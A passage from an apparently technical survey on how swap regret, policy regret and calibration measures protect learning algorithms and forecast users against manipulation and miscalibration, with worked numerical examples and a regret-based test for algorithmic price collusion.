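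Manipulation doesn't always hurt the learner much. Here the learner ends with zero, the same as at the Stackelberg outcome, although it could have earned about 5,000 by playing Mid in the second half. In auctions the harm can be severe. Hartline describes a result by Braverman and colleagues (2018) in which a seller facing a mean-based buyer extracts everything the buyer would have gained from trading.

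Ordinary no-regret learning is enough to protect the learner in two kinds of game. The first is a constant-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Low regret guarantees the learner nearly its fair value, so the leader can get only the rest. A no-regret learner is therefore safe in two-player poker but may not be in a negotiation. The second is a game in which the learner has only two actions, A and B. The only swap rule that ordinary regret leaves out is then "exchange A and B". Its gain is the gain from always playing A plus the gain from always playing B, and a no-regret learner keeps both small.

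### Why low swap regret protects

In the last 4,500 rounds of the example, the learner played Right against Down, and Mid would have earned it one more unit each round. Its swap regret is therefore 4,500, or 0.45 per round averaged over the whole game. A learner with vanishing swap regret would not keep playing Right. As Hartline explains, it starts a new record when it switches to Right, and within a few rounds that record shows that Mid is better.

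The proof that this works in every game of this type groups the rounds by the learner's action. For each action $b$ the learner played, let $\alpha^b$ be the mix of moves the leader made in those rounds. If the learner has no swap regret, $b$ is a best response to $\alpha^b$. The leader's average payoff in those rounds is therefore no more than it could get by committing to $\alpha^b$, which is at most the Stackelberg value $V$. This bound holds for every $b$, so the leader's average payoff over the whole game is also at most $V$, regardless of the order of its moves.

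If the learner has some swap regret, $b$ is only nearly a best response. Let $\rho_b$ be the average amount the learner could have gained in those rounds by switching to a better action, and let $\beta_b$ be the share of all rounds in which it played $b$. For every finite game there is a constant $C$ such that the leader earns at most $V+C\rho_b$ in those rounds. Averaging over the actions gives

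$$\text{leader's average payoff}\;\le\;\sum_b \beta_b\,(V+C\rho_b)\;=\;V+C\,r,$$

where $r$ is the learner's swap regret per round. In the Up and Down game, $C$ is 2. With a swap regret of 0.45, the bound is 0.9, exactly what the leader earned.

### When a small swap regret protects little

The constant depends on the game, and Hartline shows with a second example that it can be as large as one likes:

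| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 0 | 0, $\varepsilon$ |
| Down | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The leader wants the outcome in which it plays Up and the learner plays Left. If the leader plays Up with any positive probability, the learner slightly prefers Right, so the Stackelberg value is zero. But a learner that tolerates a swap regret of $r$ per round might play Left while the leader plays Up with probability $r/\varepsilon$. The leader then earns $r/\varepsilon$ per round, so $C=1/\varepsilon$.

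With $\varepsilon=0.01$, a swap regret of 0.01 lets the leader earn one unit in every round, the most that the game allows. A small regret means only that the learner's own loss is small, and here that loss is a hundredth of the leader's gain. If the learner's swap regret stays at this level permanently, as it may in a model that no longer learns after its release, the leader keeps earning one unit per round.

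More rounds do help a learner that keeps learning, though perhaps slowly. The best bound Hartline gives on swap regret per round is $2h\sqrt{k\ln k/n}$, for $k$ actions, $n$ rounds and payoffs between 0 and $h$. With two actions and $h=1$, this bound guarantees that the leader earns less than 0.1 per round in this game only after about 5.5 million rounds. A learner that knew its payoffs never exceeded 0.01 could set $h=0.01$ and have the same guarantee within about 560 rounds. It could not do this if other outcomes in the same game mattered a hundred times more to it.

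The theorem is therefore sound, but a claim of "low swap regret" isn't enough to apply it in a safety argument. The argument must include values for $r$ at the relevant time and for $C$. The value of $C$ depends on the payoffs of both the learner and the opponent, and a developer who doesn't know those payoffs has to plan for the worst case.

### Private information and moves in sequence

The protection theorem covers games in which each side makes one move per round and nobody has private information. It doesn't cover auctions or negotiations. Players in a Bayesian game have private information, such as how much an item is worth to them, and players in an extensive-form game make several moves in sequence.

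Swap regret has no obvious definition in such games. Suppose an item is sometimes worth a lot to a bidder and sometimes little, and the bidder bids high half the time in each case. It might be flipping a coin between the plans "always bid high" and "always bid low", or between "bid high only when the value is high" and "bid high only when the value is low". Both pairs of plans produce the same bid frequencies, but a swap rule that replaces one plan with another has different effects depending on which pair the bidder is using.

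In *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025) define profile swap regret, which avoids this problem. It treats the average play as a mixture of pairs of strategies, one for each side, and adds up what the learner could have gained by best responding to the opponent's strategy in each pair. Usually many mixtures fit, and the definition uses the one with the smallest total. They prove that a learner is safe from manipulation in these games if and only if its profile swap regret per round vanishes. They also give an efficient algorithm that keeps total profile swap regret within order $\sqrt T$.

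However, computing profile swap regret from a record of play is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for large games. So although a developer can build a learner that provably has the property, an outsider who sees only the learner's moves may be unable to check for it.

### Several learners at once

Two learners can be manipulable together even if each is safe alone. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) proves this with a matching game in which a leader and two learners each choose 0 or 1. Each learner earns one unit if it matches the leader's choice, and the leader earns one unit if the learners choose differently.

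Both learners run the same standard algorithm with vanishing swap regret. They see the same history, so they always have the same probability $p$ of choosing 1, but they draw their choices independently. They disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, which reaches its maximum of $1/2$ at $p = 1/2$, so the leader wants to keep $p$ as close to $1/2$ as possible.

It can do so by alternating 0, 1, 0, 1. Neither number gets more than one round ahead, so $p$ stays very close to one half. A fixed strategy, even a fair coin, does worse. In a long run of coin flips, one side gets ahead by chance, so both learners lean towards that side and agree more often. If both choose 1 with probability 0.6, for example, they disagree only 48% of the time.

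Collina and colleagues prove an advantage of only about 12 units per million rounds. A rough calculation suggests that the real gap is nearer 14,000 per million, or 1.4% of a unit per round. The gap is measured from what the best fixed strategy would earn against the same two algorithms, not from the Stackelberg value. So the example refutes the general claim that individual guarantees add up to a joint one, but it doesn't show that the harm is large in practice. It also shows how weak the learners' guarantee is. The leader's pattern is completely predictable, and a player who noticed it would win every round, but these learners win about half.

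Collina and colleagues also construct algorithms that are safe together. Each learner still has vanishing swap regret, and if all of them follow the scheme, the leader gains nothing by varying its strategy. The learners don't need to share any secret randomness, which matters for competing sellers who may not be allowed to exchange information. But they must compute a Nash equilibrium in every round, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Collina and colleagues prove that any fast scheme that worked in every game would yield a fast method for finding approximate Nash equilibria, and most complexity theorists doubt that one exists.

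### Opponents who react: policy regret

In the Up and Down game, the leader exploited the learner's algorithm without reacting to the learner's actual moves, so the leader could have fixed its whole schedule in advance. Other opponents react to what the learner does. A shop that cuts its prices may start a price war, and a regret calculation that holds its rival's prices fixed will overstate what the cut would have earned.

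Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argue that ordinary regret loses much of its meaning when the opponent adapts, because it compares the learner with an impossible player who can change actions without the opponent reacting. A learner can even get low regret by making the alternatives worse. Suppose the opponent responds to some action by making every option lose one unit in the next round. A learner that repeats this action forever has almost no regret, because every other action would have lost just as much in each round after the first.

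They propose policy regret instead, which asks what would have happened if the learner had taken another action all along and the opponent had reacted to that. Write $f_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)$ for the loss in round $t$, which may depend on all the learner's moves so far. Policy regret is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)\Big]\;-\;\min_{a}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(a,\dots,a).$$

No algorithm can guarantee that this grows more slowly than $T$. The proof needs only one trap:

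1. Find the action $y$ that the learner is most likely to take in the first round. With two actions, its probability is at least one half.
2. If the learner takes $y$ in the first round, make every action lose one unit in all later rounds.
3. If it takes any other action, make every action lose nothing for ever.

With two actions, the learner's expected loss is at least half a unit per round, while always taking the other action would have lost nothing. Its ordinary regret is still exactly zero, because all actions lose the same amount in any given round. The learner has no warning before its first move, which is a catastrophe in the sense that nothing it does later can repair the damage.

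The learner can do better against an opponent whose reactions depend only on the learner's last $m$ moves. It can repeat each action for a batch of rounds and judge the action by its average loss over the batch. After the first $m$ rounds of a batch, the opponent is reacting only to the current action, so the losses reflect that action's effect. Suppose there are a million rounds in batches of 100, and the learner's ordinary regret after $J$ rounds is at most $\sqrt J$. Its regret over the 10,000 batches is then at most 100 times the batch length, or 10,000 units. If $m$ is 10, the start of each batch can distort the comparison by up to 10 units, which adds up to 100,000 units over all the batches. The policy regret is therefore at most about 11% of a unit per round, compared with 0.1% for the ordinary regret bound over a million rounds. With the best batch length, the policy regret bound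 over $T$ rounds grows like $T^{2/3}$.

Another favourable case is two learners playing each other. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, prove that if both run no-regret algorithms that respond only slightly to the last few moves, as Hedge does, both also have low policy regret. But their measure counts only reactions to recent moves, and the result depends on the opponent also using such an algorithm.

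Low policy regret does not prevent manipulation either. In the Up and Down game, the leader never reacts to the learner's moves, so the learner's policy regret equals its ordinary regret, which is zero. A developer who worries about both retaliation and manipulation needs a separate guarantee against each.

### What a learner can achieve against reactive opponents

Policy regret still compares the learner with a single action repeated forever, but good play against a reactive opponent often depends on what the opponent has done. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which two players who minimise ordinary regret end up defecting and earn 0.2 each per round.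 Two players who use tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other's last move, earn 0.6 each. Yet tit-for-tat's ordinary regret grows in proportion to $T$, because ordinary regret holds the other player's cooperation fixed, and defecting would then have earned more in every round.

Liu and colleagues therefore compare the learner with strategies that may depend on the history of play, and they account for how the opponents would have reacted to those strategies. Two tit-for-tat players do well by this measure, which is called repeated policy regret. The paper also proves that a learner can keep repeated policy regret low only if the comparison strategy changes slowly over time and neither that strategy nor the opponents remember the past perfectly.

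Assuming that opponents have a short memory is not enough, because an opponent that remembers only the last round can punish the learner for ever by repeating any punishment it gave in that round. Liu and colleagues therefore assume that the influence of older events fades exponentially. If the opponents also change their strategies slowly, one of the paper's algorithms gets the average regret below $\epsilon$ after a number of rounds proportional to $1/\epsilon^4$, for a given total amount of change in the strategies. Halving $\epsilon$ then takes 16 times as many rounds, compared with four times for ordinary regret.

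These assumptions concern the opponent, which the developer usually doesn't control. They may be reasonable for a thermostat or a crowd of customers, but a determined attacker can remember whatever it likes.

### How no-swap-regret learners compare with others

Despite these limits, there is a strong case for vanishing swap regret as the standard in two-player games without private information. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) considers a learner who knows its own payoffs but not its opponent's. The opponent knows the learner's algorithm and plays the best long-run plan against it. The paper proves that every no-swap-regret algorithm is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other algorithm does at least as well against every possible opponent and clearly better against some. Hedge is not Pareto-optimal in some games.

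The proof compares the outcomes an opponent can produce against different algorithms. Over a long game, the payoffs depend only on how often each pair of actions occurs, and the learner's algorithm determines which frequencies the opponent can produce. The opponent can produce the same set of frequencies against every no-swap-regret algorithm and at least that set against every no-regret algorithm, so it has the fewest options against a no-swap-regret learner.

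Infinitely many algorithms are Pareto-optimal, and some of them do better than others against particular opponents. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues cite work on contracts in which both sides gain when the learner uses a manipulable algorithm. A developer with good reason to expect friendly partners might reasonably accept some manipulability.

### Regret as a test for collusion

Regulators worry that pricing algorithms will learn to keep prices high without an agreement between sellers. Hartline describes experiments by Calvano and colleagues (2020) in which Q-learning, a common learning method, did this when it could base its price on the previous round. The algorithms learned a pattern like tit-for-tat. Nobody had programmed them to collude, and their source code would have shown no sign of intent.

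Hartline and his co-authors propose to test sellers for low swap regret. Ordinary regret can mislead against opponents who react because it holds their actions fixed, and the test relies on this same feature. A seller that keeps its price high only because its rival would retaliate against a cut has high regret, since a cut would have been profitable if the rival's prices had stayed the same. The test therefore penalizes tit-for-tat pricing, as regret penalizes tit-for-tat in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but here the penalty is intended.

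Any seller can pass the test without help from its competitors, because algorithms with vanishing swap regret exist and are easy to run. The regulator needs data on prices and sales, but not the seller's source code. If the regulator doesn't know a seller's costs, it uses the costs that make the seller's regret smallest. A test for ordinary regret would be weaker, because it would allow outcomes that are worse for consumers, and a rival could manipulate a seller into them if the seller's algorithm guaranteed only vanishing ordinary regret.

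The amount of data could be a problem. The test passes sellers whose swap regret per round is at most a target $\bar r$ and fails those above $2\bar r$, with an error probability of at most $\delta$. The number of rounds it needs is of order

$$\left(\frac{k\,\bar p}{\alpha\,\bar r}\right)^2\log\frac{k}{\delta},$$

where $k$ is the number of price levels, $\bar p$ the highest price and $\alpha$ the smallest probability with which the seller tries any price. With 10 price levels, a top price of 1, $\alpha=0.01$, a target of 0.05 and a 5% chance of error, this comes to about two billion rounds if the constant factor is one. The formula is a worst-case bound, and later work by Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) drops some of its assumptions, including the minimum probability of trying each price. But a stricter target is always expensive under this formula, since halving $\bar r$ quadruples the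 data.

A failed test also doesn't prove collusion, because a seller who sets too high a price out of ignorance fails too. Hartline therefore describes it as a test of whether a seller behaves competitively. The test can also miss uncompetitive prices when the auditor doesn't know a seller's true costs. Hartline, Wang and Zhang simulated this case with Q-learning sellers, which could settle on high prices that would have been competitive for firms with higher costs and so pass the audit.

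## Theorems on calibration: from forecast error to decision loss

Some AI systems only output probabilities, and a person or another program decides how to act on them. A safety argument for this arrangement needs a bound on how much the decision maker can lose by trusting the forecasts. Calibration theorems provide a bound that depends on the forecast error and the stakes of each decision.

### Why perfectly calibrated forecasts can be trusted

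*Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a forecaster states a 20% chance of rain on half of all days and an 80% chance on the other half, and both figures match the observed frequencies. A decision maker carries an umbrella whenever the forecast is above 50% and earns 1 for each day that choice is right, which is 80% of days. No other rule based only on the forecast does better, because reversing the choice at either forecast would make it right on only 20% of the days with that forecast.

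The same reasoning applies to any decision. On the days with forecast $p$, the event happens a fraction $p$ of the time, so each action's average payoff on those days is what someone would calculate from $p$. The action that looks best is therefore the best one on average. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) separates two guarantees. "No surprises" means that the decision maker earns, on average, what the forecasts implied. "No regrets" means that no other way of turning forecasts into actions would have earned more. Foster and Vohra proved the converse in the 1990s, showing that if forecasts are miscalibrated, some decision maker would gain by reinterpreting them.

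The comparison covers only rules that use nothing but the forecast. Someone who also looks at the sky may do better.

### From calibration error to regret

Let $U(a,1)$ be the payoff of action $a$ if the event happens and $U(a,0)$ its payoff otherwise, and let $R$ be the gap between the highest and lowest possible payoffs. Take the days with forecast $p$, and let $q$ be the actual frequency of the event on those days. The average payoff of $a$ is then

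$$V_q(a)=q\,U(a,1)+(1-q)\,U(a,0),$$

while the forecast implies $V_p(a)$. These two numbers differ by at most $R\,|p-q|$. Now let $a$ be the best response to $p$, and $b$ any other action. Then

$$V_q(b)\;\le\;V_p(b)+R|p-q|\;\le\;V_p(a)+R|p-q|\;\le\;V_q(a)+2R|p-q|.$$

The middle step holds because $a$ looks best under $p$, and the other two replace true payoffs with forecast ones or the reverse. So on these days the decision maker loses at most $2R|p-q|$ per decision. Averaging over all the forecasts gives

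$$\text{regret per decision}\;\le\;2R\times\text{expected calibration error}.$$

Hu and Wu (2024) state this for payoffs between 0 and 1 in *Calibration Error for Decision Making* and trace it to *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023). Regret in this theorem is measured against every rule that maps forecasts to actions, so the bound also covers ordinary regret and swap regret. If the only alternative is to do nothing, which has a constant payoff, the first of the three steps adds nothing to the bound and the factor of 2 disappears.

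### A decision with a 1% threshold

Suppose an action earns 1 if it is safe and loses 99 if it is harmful, while holding back earns nothing. If the probability of harm is $p$, acting earns $(1-p)-99p=1-100p$ on average, so the best response is to act whenever $p$ is below 1%.

Over 10,000 such actions, the forecast probability of harm is always 0.5%, but the true rate is 1.5%. The forecasts imply 50 harmful actions and a profit of 5,000. Instead, 150 actions are harmful, so the decision maker gains 9,850 from the safe ones and loses 14,850 on the harmful ones. The net loss is 5,000, or 0.5 per action.

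The expected calibration error is only 0.01. In the umbrella example, the theorem bounds the loss from an error of this size at 0.02 per day. Here $R$ is 100 and holding back has a constant payoff, so the bound is 1 per action. The actual loss is half of that, and it would be 0.99 if the forecast were 0.99% and the true rate 1.99%. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.01 per action, a developer would need a calibration error of 0.0001.

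Even a measured error of 0.0001 would not show that the actions are safe if it came from a wider set of forecasts. Suppose the same forecaster also makes 990,000 perfectly calibrated forecasts about trivial matters. Its overall calibration error falls to 0.0001, but the 10,000 actions still lose 5,000. The safety argument must therefore be based on the error on the forecasts that lead to risky actions. That error may be larger than average if the system picks the actions with the lowest forecasts, since some of them are low by mistake. It can also take many actions to detect. At a true harm rate of 1.5%, there is about a 22% chance that the first 100 actions cause no harm.

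### Which losses each measure counts

Expected calibration error can also overstate the harm to decisions. Hu and Wu describe a forecaster who says 40% when the true frequency of rain is 20%, and 60% when it is 80%. The calibration error is 0.2, but someone who carries an umbrella when the chance of rain is above 50% loses nothing by relying on these forecasts, because each one is on the same side of 50% as the true frequency.

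Hu and Wu therefore propose *calibration decision loss*. For a given decision, they calculate how much more the decision maker would have earned by replacing each forecast with the observed frequency. Calibration decision loss is the largest such gain over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. It is at least the square of the expected calibration error and at most twice that error. If the expected calibration error is 0.01, the decision loss is between 0.0001 and 0.02, or between 0.01 and 2 per decision when payoffs have a range of 100.

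Other measures compare the decision maker with fewer alternatives, and one more record for the user with the 1% threshold brings out the differences.

| Actions | Forecast of harm | True rate of harm | Harmful actions | Earnings from acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 1.5% | 150 | −5,000 |
| 20,000 | 0.8% | 0.3% | 60 | 14,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.7% on average | 0.7% | 210 | 9,000 |

Both forecasts are below 1%, so the user acts every time and earns 9,000. With corrected forecasts, the user would have acted only in the second group and earned 14,000. Calibration decision loss measures this 5,000 difference.

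Kleinberg and colleagues propose **U-calibration**, which is the largest ordinary regret of any decision maker with bounded payoffs who trusts the forecasts. This user has no ordinary regret, because always acting would have earned the same 9,000 and never acting would have earned nothing. U-calibration is weaker than calibration. If a forecaster says 25% on days that are always dry and 75% on days that are always wet, the forecasts are miscalibrated, but Hu and Wu point out that nobody does worse by trusting them than by taking the best fixed action. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that training a forecaster on a single scoring rule, such as squared error, cannot guarantee low regret for every decision maker.

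*Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduces **decision calibration**, which requires forecasts to be unbiased on the occasions that lead a given decision maker to each action. In the table, all 30,000 forecasts lead to the same action. They imply 50 harmful actions in the first group and 160 in the second, and the total of 210 matches the actual number. The forecasts are therefore decision calibrated for this user, who has zero swap regret and earns exactly the 9,000 that the forecasts implied.

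A second user who should act only when the risk is below 0.6% would fare much worse. This user would act in the first group, where the true rate is 1.5%, but not in the second, where it is 0.3%. The guarantee from decision calibration applies only to decision makers for whom it has been established.

For the approximate version, Tang, Fang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* that swap regret is at most $2L|A|\epsilon$. Here $L$ is the rate at which payoffs change with the probability, $|A|$ is the number of actions, and $\epsilon$ is the largest bias for any one action, averaged over all occasions, with occasions that lead to other actions counted as zero. The argument is the same as before, except that it groups the days by action instead of by forecast. For the original 10,000 actions, $L$ is 100, $|A|$ is 2 and $\epsilon$ is 0.01, so the bound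 is 4 per action, eight times the actual loss.

**Smooth calibration error**, which treats nearby forecasts as nearly the same, gives the least protection to someone with a sharp threshold. It is about 0.00001 for the record in the table, because the forecasts of 0.5% and 0.8% are close together and their errors cancel. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (Hartline, Wu and Yang, 2025) gives a more extreme example, in which a forecaster says 50.01% on days that are always dry and 49.99% on days that are always wet. The smooth calibration error is about 0.01%, but someone who carries an umbrella only when the forecast is above 50% is wrong every day.

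Their remedy is to add random noise to the forecasts before anyone acts on them. The noise hides the difference between 50.01% and 49.99%, so the decision maker is right about half the time, as with a constant forecast of 50%. If the forecasts are within an average distance $\epsilon$ of perfectly calibrated ones, the decision loss after adding noise is of order $\sqrt\epsilon$, and no other way of processing the forecasts guarantees a better order. If $\epsilon=0.00001$, payoffs have a range of 100 and the constant factor is one, the loss is still about 0.3 per action.

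### How fast the errors can shrink

The table gives the best known guarantees for yes-or-no events that an adversary chooses, as averages over $T$ rounds and without constant factors.

| Measure | Who is protected | Compared with | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-calibration | Everyone with bounded payoffs | The best fixed action | $T^{-1/2}$ |
| Swap regret, through decision calibration | Everyone with at most $k$ actions | Swapping one action for another | $\sqrt{k\ln T/T}$ |
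| Calibration decision loss | Everyone with bounded payoffs | Any rule from forecasts to actions | $T^{-1/2}\log T$ |
| Expected calibration error | Everyone with bounded payoffs | Any rule from forecasts to actions | $T^{-0.337}$ |
| Smooth calibration error | People who add noise before acting | Any rule from forecasts to actions | $T^{-1/2}$, for a decision loss of $T^{-1/4}$ |

Calibration decision loss can shrink faster than calibration error because most forecasts are too far from any one decision maker's threshold for their errors to change the decision. For example, a forecaster might use 1,000 different probabilities 1,000 times each over a million rounds. Known methods typically achieve errors of about $1/\sqrt{1000}$, which give a calibration error of about 0.032. For someone with a threshold of 50%, only forecasts within 0.032 of the threshold can lead to a wrong choice. These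 are about 6% of all forecasts, and each adds a loss of at most 0.063, so the average loss is at most 0.004. Hu and Wu turn this idea into an efficient algorithm whose guarantee holds for all decisions at once.

These rates are slow for high-stakes decisions. *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) proves that $N^3$ rounds are enough for a calibration error of $1/N$. At that rate, reaching the error of 0.0001 that the 1% decision needs would take a trillion rounds. Hu and Wu's algorithm would need about 60 billion for the same protection if its constant factor is one. Calibration can be much easier on data that no adversary controls, but anyone who relies on this in a safety argument has to explain why the data will stay that way.

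Most of the recent progress on expected calibration error comes from analyzing a two-player game on a row of cells. One player points to an empty cell, and the other puts a plus or minus sign there. Before doing so, the second player may erase minus signs to the left and plus signs to the right. Roughly, the cells represent forecast values, and each surviving sign represents a bias that the forecaster has failed to remove. *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (2024) shows that a variant of this game determines whether anyone can beat Foster and Vohra's rate, and uses it to prove both the first improvement on that rate and the current lower bound of $T^{-0.456}$ per round.

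Dai and Fishelson found a better strategy for placing signs, which gives the rate in the table. After a billion rounds, it improves on Foster and Vohra's bound by about 7%, if the constant factors are equal. Their formula for converting game results into calibration rates cannot give anything better than $T^{-0.4}$, however well the second player does, so closing the gap would take another idea. Their proof doesn't provide a practical algorithm. Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound*, gives an efficient forecaster that improves on Foster and Vohra's rate by an unspecified amount.

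For smooth calibration error, fair coin flips are not enough to prove that no forecaster can beat the rate in the table. The number of heads drifts from its expected value by about $\sqrt T$, but a forecaster can cancel the drift with slightly biased forecasts that add almost nothing to the error. Ji and Gu, who developed some of the proof ideas with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, use an adversary who makes this cancellation increase the error. The adversary raises the chance of the next event when there have been more events than the forecasts implied, and lowers it when there have been fewer. The forecaster can then cancel the excess or shortfall only by making its high forecasts too high and its low forecasts too low, which increases smooth calibration error. If the excess or shortfall still reaches $\sqrt T/3$, the adversary repeats one outcome until the end so that the forecaster cannot reduce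 it. The proven minimum error is small in absolute terms, at about 58 over a million rounds.

### More than two outcomes

Many decisions depend on more than a yes-or-no question. A medical system may have to assign probabilities to ten diagnoses. Full calibration then requires that whenever the system states a particular list of ten probabilities, all ten match how often those diagnoses occur in such cases. There are so many possible lists that most hardly ever recur. Zhao and colleagues note that the number of samples needed for full calibration grows exponentially with the number of outcomes.

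The sequential version has the same problem. With $d+1$ outcomes, Foster and Vohra's method has an average error of order $T^{-1/(d+2)}$. For ten outcomes, an error of 0.1 takes about 100 billion rounds if the constant factor is one, and halving the error takes 2,048 times as many. *High dimensional online calibration in polynomial time* (2025) gives an algorithm that needs fewer rounds when there are very many outcomes. For a fixed error $\epsilon$, the number of rounds is polynomial in $d$, but the exponent is of order $1/\epsilon^2$. *High-Dimensional Calibration from Swap Regret* obtains the same bound with a more general method. According to *Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for Convex Losses* (2026), later work proved that the number of rounds must grow exponentially in some power of $1/\epsilon$ once there are enough outcomes.

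Decision-based guarantees avoid most of this difficulty. *Improved Multi-Dimensional Forecasting for Swap Regret* (Rivkin, Deo-Campo Vuong and colleagues, 2026) considers all decision makers with at most $k$ actions. Each decision maker divides the possible forecasts into up to $k$ regions, one for each best response. A forecaster with little bias in every such region gives all of these decision makers low swap regret. The paper's method achieves total swap regret of order $dL\sqrt{kT\ln T}$. With ten outcomes, two actions, 100 million rounds and $L=5$ (the highest possible value for ten outcomes and payoffs between 0 and 1), the bound is about 3% per round if the constant factor is one, compared with a calibration error of about 19% from Foster and Vohra's method.

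This algorithm must know $k$ in advance and takes a very long time to run. Rivkin and colleagues have a fast version for a small number of outcomes. They also show that removing the dependence on $k$ would bring a breakthrough on calibration error, so this dependence will probably remain. Checking decision calibration takes few samples, but *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that it is computationally intractable in general, even for decision makers with two actions.

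The best achievable U-calibration error is smaller still. *Optimal Multiclass U-Calibration Error and Beyond* proves that for $K$ outcomes the optimal total error is of order $\sqrt{KT}$, or about 0.03% per round in the same example. The usual algorithms achieve regret no better than order $\sqrt T$ even for squared error, where $\log T$ is possible, but Frongillo, Luo and colleagues (2026) show in *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration* that this weakness is not inherent to U-calibration.

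### What an auditor can measure

An auditor usually has only a finite sample of forecasts and outcomes, a case the theorems so far do not address. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster spreads its forecasts evenly between 1/3 and 2/3 and never repeats one exactly. A rule that replaced each forecast with the outcome that followed would have been right every time, so the forecaster appears badly miscalibrated however large the sample is. Bairaktari and colleagues use this example to prove that no measure of calibration error can both protect everyone who best responds to the exact forecast and approach zero on large samples from a calibrated forecaster.

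They get around this by having the decision maker round forecasts before acting on them. Many events then share each rounded value, so the auditor can compare that value with how often those events occurred. With $m$ rounded values and $T$ samples, the error is of order $1/m+\sqrt{m/T}$, or about 0.02 for 100 values and a million samples. Bairaktari and colleagues also construct a softer version of rounding with a nearly optimal error.

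This is far too coarse for the 1% decision. Rounding down to whole percentages turns both 0.5% and 0.99% into zero, and when payoffs span a range of 100, an error of 0.02 can lead to losses larger than the entire gain from a safe action. An audit of high-stakes forecasts needs much finer categories near zero and many more samples to fill them.

Gopalan and colleagues instead restrict the alternatives to reinterpretations that keep forecasts in the same order, and show that an auditor can then estimate the decision loss efficiently. This restriction suits a forecaster whose forecasts are all too high or all too low. The auditor would find no loss for the 1% user in the 30,000-action record, because that user's mistake was to trust the lower forecast more than the higher one, and correcting it would reverse their order. They also allow a limited number of reversals, which requires more samples.

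### Acting on forecasts known to be imperfect

A decision maker who expects some miscalibration can adjust the threshold. In *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, Rothblum and Yona (2022) look for the threshold that minimizes worst-case regret when the calibration error may be as large as $\alpha$.

For the 1% decision, suppose any forecast may be wrong by up to $\alpha$, and the forecast $p$ is smaller than $\alpha$. If the true risk is as high as $p+\alpha$, acting has a regret of $100(p+\alpha)-1$. If the true risk is zero, holding back has a regret of 1. These regrets are equal when $p=2\%-\alpha$, which is the new threshold once $\alpha$ exceeds 1%.

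| Largest possible error $\alpha$ | Act if the forecast is below |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1% |
| 1% | 1% |
| 1.5% | 0.5% |
| 2% or more | Never act |

With an error of exactly 1%, as in the original example, the threshold does not move. The decision maker still acts on the forecast of 0.5% and loses 0.5 each time, because the rule gives a missed gain the same weight as a loss of the same size, and the forecast might have been too high rather than too low. Someone who wanted the best worst-case payoff would act only if $p+\alpha$ were below 1%, and so would never act with an error of 1%. That standard may be more appropriate for safety, but it gives up all the benefits of acting.

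If only the average error is limited, a few forecasts could be very wrong, and the threshold in Rothblum and Yona's formula changes abruptly. It stays at 1% until $\alpha$ reaches 1%, but by the time $\alpha$ is 1.02%, the rule permits action only on the lowest forecast on the scale. A small disagreement about the size of the error can therefore completely change the recommended policy.

Rothblum and Yona tested their approach on records of 2,159 patients with traumatic brain injury, predicting who would die within six months. With little training data, adjusted thresholds gave better decisions than the standard ones. With more data, the model was better calibrated, and assuming a large error did more harm than good. The model was much worse calibrated for patients who had suffered a lack of oxygen. For this group, using the model with some standard thresholds was worse than having no model,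 and an adjusted threshold with $\alpha=0.2$ effectively removed the harm.

Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, instead assume the decision maker knows that forecasts pass certain calibration tests exactly, but not whether they pass others. They recommend the policy with the highest average payoff in the worst case consistent with the tests the forecasts are known to pass.

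Suppose half of the forecasts for the 1% decision are 0.2% and half are 1.2%, and the decision maker knows only that the overall average of 0.7% is right. A decision maker who trusts the forecasts acts only when the forecast is 0.2%. If the forecasts are correct, this policy earns an average of 0.4 per occasion. But the true risk could be 1.4% when the forecast is 0.2%, and zero when it is 1.2%, in which case the same policy loses an average of 0.2. Acting every time earns an average of 0.3 in both cases. No policy can guarantee more, because the risk might be 0.7% on every occasion, and then no policy can earn more than 0.3. Acting every time is therefore the robust policy, and it is a best response to an adjusted forecast of 0.7% on every occasion. Kiyani and colleagues show how to calculate the adjustment in general.

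Under decision calibration, the adjustment disappears, and trusting the forecasts is again the policy with the best worst case. Because the forecasts are unbiased for each action, a decision maker who trusts them earns what they imply in every world consistent with the guarantee. In one of those worlds every forecast is correct, and no other policy earns more there. The user in the 30,000-action record was therefore behaving sensibly. Better information would have earned the user another 5,000, but the known guarantees gave no safe way to earn that extra amount.

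In experiments on two datasets, a robust policy did better than trusting the forecasts when the data shifted in ways that preserved the known guarantees, and it lost little performance when there was no shift. The theorem does not cover shifts that break the guarantees.

### Calibration without knowledge

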